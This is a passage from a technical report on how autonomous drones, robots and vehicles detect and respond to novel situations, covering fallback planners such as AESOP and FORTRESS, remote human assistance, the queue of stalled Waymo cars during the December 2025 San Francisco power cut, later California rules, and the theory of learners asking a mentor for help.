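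The researchers then simulated 500 flights in which something dangerous appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone always reached the fallback region that the language model chose. The success rate was 23% for a version of Fallback-Safe MPC that ignored the delay, and 15% for a planner that looked for a fallback only after the answer came. The Fallback-Safe version kept fallback plans ready but flew on normally while it waited. In one flight, the language model picked a grassy area that was within reach at the time of the alarm but out of reach by the time the answer arrived.

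These figures are strong evidence that a planner has to allow for the delay. They don't measure whether the language model chose well, because a flight counted as a success if the drone reached the chosen region, even if that region was the wrong choice.

The choices were also right on the real drone in the few scenes tested, which were the ones from the beginning of this section. When another drone was on its red landing box, the real drone diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding zone and hovered. It slowed down for the keyboard, then carried on and landed.

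### FORTRESS

AESOP's engineers have to define the fallback regions in advance, and its planner checks only whether the drone can physically reach them. A car park may generally be a good place to land, but not when it is full of people. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a system called FORTRESS, which does most of its slow reasoning before there is an alarm.

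#### Finding places to go

Engineers write general strategies such as "land on an empty, flat roof". Periodically during normal flight, the drone sends a camera image to Molmo, a model that handles images and text, and prompts it to point to such roofs. Molmo returns positions in the image, which the drone converts into locations in space using its depth camera and stores as possible goals. Some of these goals may be unsuitable, because Molmo sometimes points to roofs with people or cars on them.

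#### Recognising dangerous places by their meaning

FORTRESS also asks a language model to list the kinds of danger that the surroundings might hold, such as "near human", "high temperature" or "worker injury". It then measures how close in meaning a description of a place is to each danger. The distance D is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For each danger, engineers choose a threshold Δ such that nearly all descriptions from past safe operation lie further away than Δ. A place counts as unsafe if

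θ = Δ − D > 0

For example, ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walked through a room under construction. It had safely passed people and ladders before. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Δ for "worker injury" is 0.40, and that the distances are 0.50 for "ladder", 0.45 for "person" and 0.30 for "person on a ladder". Only the last has a positive θ, of 0.10. In the actual test, FORTRESS also accepted the person and the ladder separately. It flagged the person on the ladder, whom the robot might knock off, without an earlier example of such an accident.

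#### Planning the route

After an alarm, the planner searches for a route to one of the stored goals that keeps the worst value of θ as low as possible, over all points on the route and all dangers, including ordinary collisions. It accepts the route only if that worst value is zero or less. It uses the worst value because an average would let fifty safe points outweigh one point inside a fire. The planner grows a tree of short random path segments and discards any that enter an unsafe place. If it can't reach one goal safely, it tries the next goal and then the next strategy.

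#### Results

FORTRESS runs its slow steps before the emergency. These took between 4 and 16 seconds each on the real drone's system. After the alarm, checking a place for danger took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds on average. A car at 15 m/s would travel about 19 metres in that time. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't ensure before the alarm that the vehicle can reach a safe goal, and its proof applies only after the planner has found a route.

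Ganai and colleagues compared their danger check with asking a language model directly whether a place was safe. The table shows the results for the construction room.

| Method | Unsafe places caught | Safe places accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% |
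| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% |

The researchers rank the methods by the average of the two columns, which puts FORTRESS with Qwen2 first at 90%. For a robot near people, the first column probably matters more, and both language models did better on it. But they took about three seconds per answer, which is slow for a planner that has to check many places.

The choice of embedding model also made a large difference, and the best model changed from test to test. On written scenes for an autonomous boat, Voyage AI averaged 97% and Qwen2 only 72%, but Qwen2 scored higher in the construction room. An engineer preparing a robot for a new kind of place can't tell which model to use without testing them on examples of the dangers there, which aren't available when the situation is novel.

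In a driving simulator adapted for drones, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof in more than 90% of cases. It found no plan when every roof had something unsafe on it. A planner based on AESOP ignored the meaning of places and chose routes close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another planner kept its distance from every object, even harmless ones, and often found no route at all.

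The real drone flew over a model town. One roof was on fire, one had a ladder and warning tape, and one was a car park with two vehicles. The drone landed on a roof garden. None of these obstacles moved, and FORTRESS keeps a fixed distance from each danger. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles, wind and slippery ground for future work, though in one simple simulation a drone replans as a skydiver and a box descend.

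### Revising the model of the world

AESOP and FORTRESS choose a reaction but don't change the robot's knowledge. A system can also adapt by changing its model of the world or working out new behaviour. Adaptation is most useful when the novelty persists. If a road has become icy, for example, a car that stops once and then drives on with its old braking model still isn't accounting for the ice.

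In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024), Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested HYDRA, a planner that adapts to novelty. In their military simulations, aircraft had to destroy a radar station while avoiding missiles from the ground. HYDRA uses a written model of the world that includes facts such as the missiles' range. After each mission, it compares the outcome with its prediction. If the two differ too much, it changes one fact at a time, for instance by adding one map square to the missile range, and simulates the mission again. It keeps the change that best explains the outcome.

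In the simpler of two simulators, these repairs took between 6.5 and 74 seconds. They happened after the mission, so they could help only the next one. HYDRA typically lost an aircraft to the missiles before it worked out that they had a longer range.

In the more realistic simulator, the same planner without repairs never destroyed the target after the novelty appeared. With repairs, it succeeded in 64% of missions when the target became harder to destroy and in 71% when severe weather blocked part of the area. Against longer-range missiles, it succeeded in only 9%, though the share of aircraft that survived rose from 0 to 64%. In two of the four tests, HYDRA also detected a novelty that wasn't there in about a fifth of ordinary missions.

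Some repairs worked for the wrong reason. When new enemy jets appeared, HYDRA often concluded that the ground missiles had a longer range. It therefore routed the aircraft away from the missile site, which also happened to take it away from the jets. If the jets had been on the other side, the same mistake could have sent the aircraft towards them. The researchers had also chosen by hand which facts HYDRA could change, so it could only explain a novelty by changing those facts.

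The autonomous ship that Vázquez and colleagues simulated adapts during the voyage instead. Its software updates the probabilities of passing from one traffic situation to another, then calculates how likely a failure is within the next 50 situations. If failure is too likely, the software rules out up to four of the most dangerous situations, one by one, and the ship makes a crash stop before entering them. This met the safety requirements in 14 of 20 test variants, all of which a fixed controller failed. But the requirements were extremely loose, and one allowed any probability of a near-collision below 95%. The study shows that a ship can recalculate its controller in operation, but a controller that meets such a limit may still be very dangerous.

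### Finding a new action on the spot

*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to adapt within seconds. The method uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error both to raise the alarm and to choose what to do, on the assumption that a car which makes its view more familiar is probably also making itself safer. After an alarm, the car tries a combination of steering, throttle and braking, measures how fast the error is growing, and uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. It does this for 30 steps, which takes less than two seconds.

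The researchers tested the method in nine simulated street scenes with a stationary obstacle, such as a parked car or a vending machine. A car that did nothing always crashed. At 20 km/h, the car using the method avoided a collision in 71% of runs, compared with 24% for random actions. At 30 km/h, when the researchers triggered the response by hand, the figures were 69% and 25%.

The most important comparison, with plain braking, is missing. The car detected the obstacles from about 8 metres away on average. A car at 20 km/h that takes 0.6 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 6.4 metres, so braking might have done as well or better. The link between familiarity and safety is also weak. Some runs succeeded because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. A lane that looks empty is familiar, but it may be for oncoming traffic.

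Five years later, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, moved the trial and error from the road to a simulation that the robot runs itself. They left the robot policy π0.5 unchanged and added a monitor that estimates whether it is still making progress. When progress stalls, a planner uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after each movement. The planner tries many short sequences of movements in this model, carries out the start of the best one, and then returns control to π0.5. In the test on a real robot, each round of planning took 0.108 seconds.

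On ten simulated kitchen tasks with altered starting positions, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 pairs of runs. The planner rescued 369 runs that would have failed (45% of the failures) and caused 102 that would have succeeded to fail (4.7% of the successes). At those rates, the previous section's formula for interventions implies that the planner would do more harm than good for a policy that already succeeds more than about 91% of the time. However, the monitor intervened less often on easier tasks. On one that π0.5 completed 98% of the time, it intervened in 5 of 300 runs and caused none to fail.

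A real robot arm opened a lunchbox in 60% of 50 runs with the planner and 40% of 120 runs without it. The monitor triggered at least once in every failed run with the planner, so missed detections did not explain those failures. In simulation, the world model sometimes wrongly predicted that the arm had grasped a thin wine bottle, and the arm then knocked it over.

The speed comes from training in advance. For each simulated task, Crosby and colleagues trained the monitor and the world model on 200 runs with the same kinds of disturbance as in the test, and neither learned anything new during operation. When the researchers made the disturbances 50% larger, the planner still raised the success rate by 11.5 to 18 percentage points on four tasks, which suggests that it can handle somewhat more extreme versions of familiar disturbances. The tests don't show how it would handle an object whose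 behaviour was not in the world model's training data.

### The interpreter is also a learned component

All of these methods except HYDRA and the ship's controller rely on learned components to interpret the scene or choose a response. A learned interpreter may misinterpret the scene for the same reason the original system did. The experiments on shared errors showed that a second model adds no safety when it agrees with the first on a wrong answer.

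How serious this is depends on how much the two have in common. A large language model has learned from far more varied material than a drone's own software. The drone's training data may not include a burning roof, but language models have learned from many descriptions of fires. GPT-4 caught 89% of dangerous scenes, which supports this view, and current models would probably do better.

However, GPT-4 was given accurate written descriptions of those scenes. A real robot has to produce the description itself, usually with a learned object detector. Sinha and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with traps such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Their best text-based alarm was right 94% of the time with corrected object lists but only 70% with the detector's own lists, partly because the detector often described real stop signs as pictures of stop signs. It had been trained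 on photographs, so the simulator's graphics were also novel to it. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because it can't reason about objects that are missing from the list or mislabeled. GPT-4V, which could process images, reached 90% when given the image instead of a list, but this approach depends on the same camera as the rest of the system.

Interpretation also causes systems to dismiss some real dangers they had detected. The detector in the earlier example raised 95 real alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 scenes. If GPT-4 reviewed them with the error rates from the air-taxi test, it would dismiss about 900 of the false alarms but also about 10 of the real ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 8.7% to 46%. This is worthwhile if every reaction is disruptive, but not if the 10 dismissed dangers are deadly.

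The best reply to the objection is to limit what a misreading can do. In AESOP, the language model never steers. It returns a choice from a short list, and the planner has already checked that the drone can carry out every fallback on that list without breaking its physical limits. Even a random answer would lead to a region that the drone can reach. This is a real protection against nonsense output, but it leaves several gaps:

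- "Continue" is always on the list. If the model takes a dangerous scene for a harmless one, the robot goes back to the plan that the alarm had interrupted.
- A place can be physically reachable and still be wrong, like the car park full of people. FORTRESS checks for this, but with embeddings and a list of dangers that come from learned models, so the objection applies again. A danger that resembles nothing on the list may pass.
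- As with any fallback, ice or a misjudged distance can make an approved plan unsafe.
- Nobody consults the interpreter if the novelty detector stays silent.

Engineers can narrow the first gap by making "continue" harder to choose, for example by letting the robot resume only at reduced speed until the object is out of its path. They could also widen it by accident. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from the language model's verdicts, so that a harmless object such as a keyboard doesn't trigger a second query and another needless slowdown. But if the model wrongly classified a danger as harmless, the robot would store it as a familiar scene and raise no alarm the next time.

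## Asking a human for help

Unlike a learned interpreter, a person brings knowledge from outside any training set. There are three ways to use it:

- **Handing over control:** a person on board takes over the driving.
- **Remote driving:** a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link.
- **Remote assistance:** a person elsewhere gives advice or permission, and the vehicle keeps driving itself.

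### Handing control to a person on board

UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. Most drivers touch the controls well before that. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages for individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent.

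Drivers who take over from an automated system need time before they can drive well. In a simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared drivers given seven seconds' warning of an obstacle with drivers given five. Those given five decided faster but generally handled the situation less well.

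Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable allowance when the car is approaching a motorway exit on its planned route. It is less suitable when the car detects something unfamiliar, because the driver first has to work out what is strange about the scene. A driver who has been reading may look up and see an ordinary road, with an overturned lorry still hidden behind a van.

A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, so its operator has to provide the person from a distance.

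### Who may move a stopped vehicle

Remote driving depends on a fast connection because the operator sees a delayed picture and each command takes time to reach the vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, surveyed seven American companies in early 2026. One company, Motional, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to its staff and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. If someone drove a car over such a link at motorway speed (30 m/s), the car would travel 11 metres before a command could arrive, not counting the operator's own reaction time. At 10 mph, the highest speed at which Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars, it would travel 1.7 metres.

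Remote assistance tolerates delay much better because the vehicle does the braking and steering. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Waymo's agents answer specific questions that a car sends, and the car can use or reject the answer. The agents don't watch the cars continuously.

As in the dependability cage, a person often has to release a stopped vehicle, but who that person is varies. A 2021 German law requires a technical supervisor, who can stop a vehicle or authorise particular manoeuvres, as Aniculaesei and colleagues describe. At Waymo, an agent's answer lets the car continue if the car's own software accepts the answer. Only the company's Event Response Team, a US-based team that handles crashes and emergencies, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends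 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo said that it had never used this power on American roads (Interaksyon's 2026 article of the same title).

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also gives the police and emergency services a role. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle, and either let an emergency official move it or move it themselves as the official directs. During a traffic stop, they may not move the vehicle unless an officer tells them to.

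Designers have to decide whether the vehicle may reject its human helper's advice. A vehicle that always follows advice will act on bad advice too, while one that can reject it may stay where it is even when the helper has correctly judged that the road is clear. All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Being able to reject advice gives little protection when the vehicle can't detect that the advice is wrong, and a vehicle asks for help because it is already uncertain about the situation.

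The vehicle also needs a fallback if no human answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that the lack of an answer not affect safety. The truck would then make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's cars instead waited at dark traffic lights in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

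A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, as human drivers in California should. Sometimes a car also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and stood still until somebody answered.

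Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explained that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. The city's transport agency answered two weeks later on behalf of its police, fire and emergency departments (SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026)). Together the two filings give this timeline:

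| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic; firefighters have to move it |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
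| 17:32 | A building fire breaks out in Chinatown; a Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

At 17:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the car blocking the fire engine (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026)). City dispatchers were already having trouble reaching the company. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

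Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. It pointed out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest by hand, at least 63 cases according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (Its summary also mentions "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

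Even if every long stop happened at a dark light, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings went smoothly, so the cars did fairly well at individual junctions. But the city identified 42 separate incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency thinks it undercounted because its staff were busy with the emergency.

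Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours, but the fire crew at the substation was blocked well before 17:00. That could have been an isolated case. Waymo also knew of only two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city found at least four.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage hit mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Lost connections could therefore have contributed, since a car without a connection can't receive an answer. Waymo blames the number of requests, and this explanation fits because nearly all the cars got moving again without anyone touching them.

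### How the queue grows

A support team can be comfortably staffed one day and overwhelmed the next. Suppose 300 cars share 10 operators, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The team can answer 20 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car sends a request for help about once an hour. That makes 5 requests a minute across the fleet, which keep 2.5 operators busy on average. The other seven or eight are idle, and a manager might well wonder whether the company needs them.

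During a power cut, each of the 300 cars reaches a traffic light that is out after every 3 minutes of driving and requests help from a human operator. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send about 86 requests a minute, but the operators can answer only 20. At that rate, each car gets an answer once every 15 minutes (300/20), so it drives for 3 minutes and stands still for 12.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
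|---|---|---|
| Requests answered per minute | 5 | 20 |
| Operators busy | 2.5 | 10 |
| Time at a standstill per request | 30 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | 2 or 3 | 240 |

In general, if N cars drive for d minutes between requests, and c operators each take s minutes per answer, then an overloaded team leaves each car standing for

Ns/c − d

minutes per request. Here that is 300 × 0.5/10 − 3, or 12.

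Having the cars ask for help less often works much better than hiring more operators. With 20 operators, each car would still be stopped for 4.5 minutes at every request, and removing the queue would take about 43 operators. If each car asked only once every 30 minutes of driving, the cars would send about 10 requests a minute, which the original team could handle.

Real queues are worse than the example suggests because stopped cars block other cars, including others from the same fleet. If an operator answers the second car in a line, it still cannot move until someone has answered the first. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking one another. He suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are poor enough to cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

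Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 30 in the example. Not all of Waymo's cars are on the road at once, and the company hasn't published how often they request help or how long an answer takes, so nobody outside it can calculate its real margin. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its vehicles request help.

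#### Novelty that strikes a whole fleet

A company that plans its staffing from average demand assumes that its cars need help independently of one another. If that were true in the example, 20 or more requests would arrive in the same minute roughly once every five years. A power cut immediately causes that many requests a minute and can keep them coming for hours. The spare operators then provide no real reserve, just as a second copy of a neural network provides none because it fails on the same inputs as the first.

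In San Francisco, the individual scenes may not have been very unusual. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights, and its method had worked in smaller outages. This time more lights were dark at once, but no single car could see how many from its own cameras, so an onboard novelty detector would have had little to flag. The number of questions arriving at the support centre, however, was a clear sign, and somebody could have acted on it within minutes.

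### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as having no power. Cars that meet a dark light there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo describes the result as navigating "more decisively". It says it chose the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment.

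This is a good fix for the queue, because one human decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones. The reaction threshold from earlier in the report also supports it. A 12-minute wait is at least 24 times as disruptive as a 30-second one, so if nothing else changes, the probability of harm that justifies a question should rise by the same factor. A car that keeps the same threshold regardless of the queue's length will ask too often when waits are longest.

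But the change also removes human help from junctions where it might be useful. Michele Riva, a passenger that evening, said that his car had coped well on quieter streets and then stopped before a "very dense intersection" where many people were crossing (Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Information about the outage explains the dark traffic light, but the car must still judge when a gap in the crowd is safe. We will need data from the next large outage to judge whether Waymo's cars now handle such junctions well.

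The critics mostly faulted the company's planning, not the driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules on remote operations that include a backup for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*).

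The most serious objection is about earthquakes. Marking a region as blacked out works for blackouts, which Waymo has now experienced. After an earthquake, the cars might encounter cracked roads, fallen cables and people walking in the street. No single instruction covers all of these, and Waymo might be unable to send one if the phone network is down.

Smith objects to the design of the car. He thinks a car that pauses in an active lane while it waits for an answer, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE's scale, not level 4. He has pushed for years for the standard to set a minimum quality for the place where a vehicle stops. Such a rule would require a car to pull over after a certain time without an answer, as Aurora says its trucks do. A car in gridlock might find no space, but many of the cars could probably have cleared the junctions in the first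 hour.

### What regulators did afterwards

On 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)), but it published the figures three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff. City officials and Waymo agreed that emergency workers were having to move too many of its cars.

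California's revised rules for autonomous vehicles followed on 28 April. The state's DMV had published a first draft in August 2024, before the power cut, but several of the rules would have helped that evening. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official request, according to the DMV.

The 30-second limit applies to requests from firefighters and police, but not to requests from the cars themselves. A company must tell the DMV how it decides how many remote agents to have available, but the rule doesn't set a number. A state that wanted to prevent another queue could instead ask for a stress test that measures how long a car would wait if the whole fleet in a city needed help at once.

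The new reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must report each "immobilization", including whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the term covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that blocks a junction for 12 minutes and then continues by itself doesn't count. More than 96% of the long stops on 20 December would therefore be missing from the DMV's data, although the Public Utilities Commission separately collects stops of two minutes or more.

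In August 2026, the Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in California, including Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A larger fleet makes the queue problem harder unless support capacity grows enough to meet peak demand, not just average demand.

### The theory of asking for help

Computer scientists have also studied mathematically when a machine should ask. Most theories of learning assume that the learner can try every action and recover from the bad ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. In their setting, some mistakes are irreparable, and the learner can consult a mentor:

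1. At each of T steps, the learner meets a situation x.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor what to do.
3. The chosen action a avoids catastrophe at that step with probability μ(x, a).
4. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all steps.

Small risks matter because they compound over many steps. A learner that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

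Their first result is discouraging. In general, any learner must either keep asking at a constant rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The second result is positive but needs two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough that a learner could pick it up in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and the mentor's answers must carry over to similar situations. If m(x) is the action that the mentor would take in x, the second condition is

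|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If the learner is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if L is 0.01, copying an action from a situation 0.1 units away adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

The learner builds a policy from the mentor's answers. Before acting on that policy, it uses a novelty detector that checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, the learner asks the mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps T grows, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

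*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to settings where each action also affects which situations come next, some actions can't be undone, and the learner never gets to start again. The paper proves that the learner can earn almost as much reward per step as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. This is a strong result because it shows that a machine can become self-sufficient in a dangerous environment without first making fatal mistakes.

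#### The assumptions on the road

The theory assumes a mentor who always answers before the learner has to act, which the cars in San Francisco did not have. It also doesn't account for queues or the harm of blocking a street while waiting. It limits how many questions one learner asks over a long time but does little to restrict when they are asked. Each of 300 cars could ask very rarely over a year, and all of them could still ask in the same ten minutes.

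The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. A learner that matches a mentor who misjudges a school bus will pass the school bus.

The most doubtful assumption for a vehicle is that answers carry over to similar situations, because someone has to define "similar". Waymo's regional instruction relies on this assumption by applying one answer to every dark traffic light in a district. That is reasonable for two quiet junctions, but less so for a quiet one and a crowded one. If similarity is measured by comparing pixels, the assumption fails for the two nearly identical zebra-crossing scenes from Rausch and colleagues. A better measure would have to place those scenes far apart, and a system would probably have to learn it from data.

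Detailed descriptions make the learning slow, too. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each situation, and each answer applies to a square with sides of 0.1. Then 100 answers cover every possible situation. With ten numbers, it takes 10 billion answers, and a camera image contains millions of numbers. The proof still holds in the limit, but a fleet would need a much more compact description of traffic to keep the number of questions practical.
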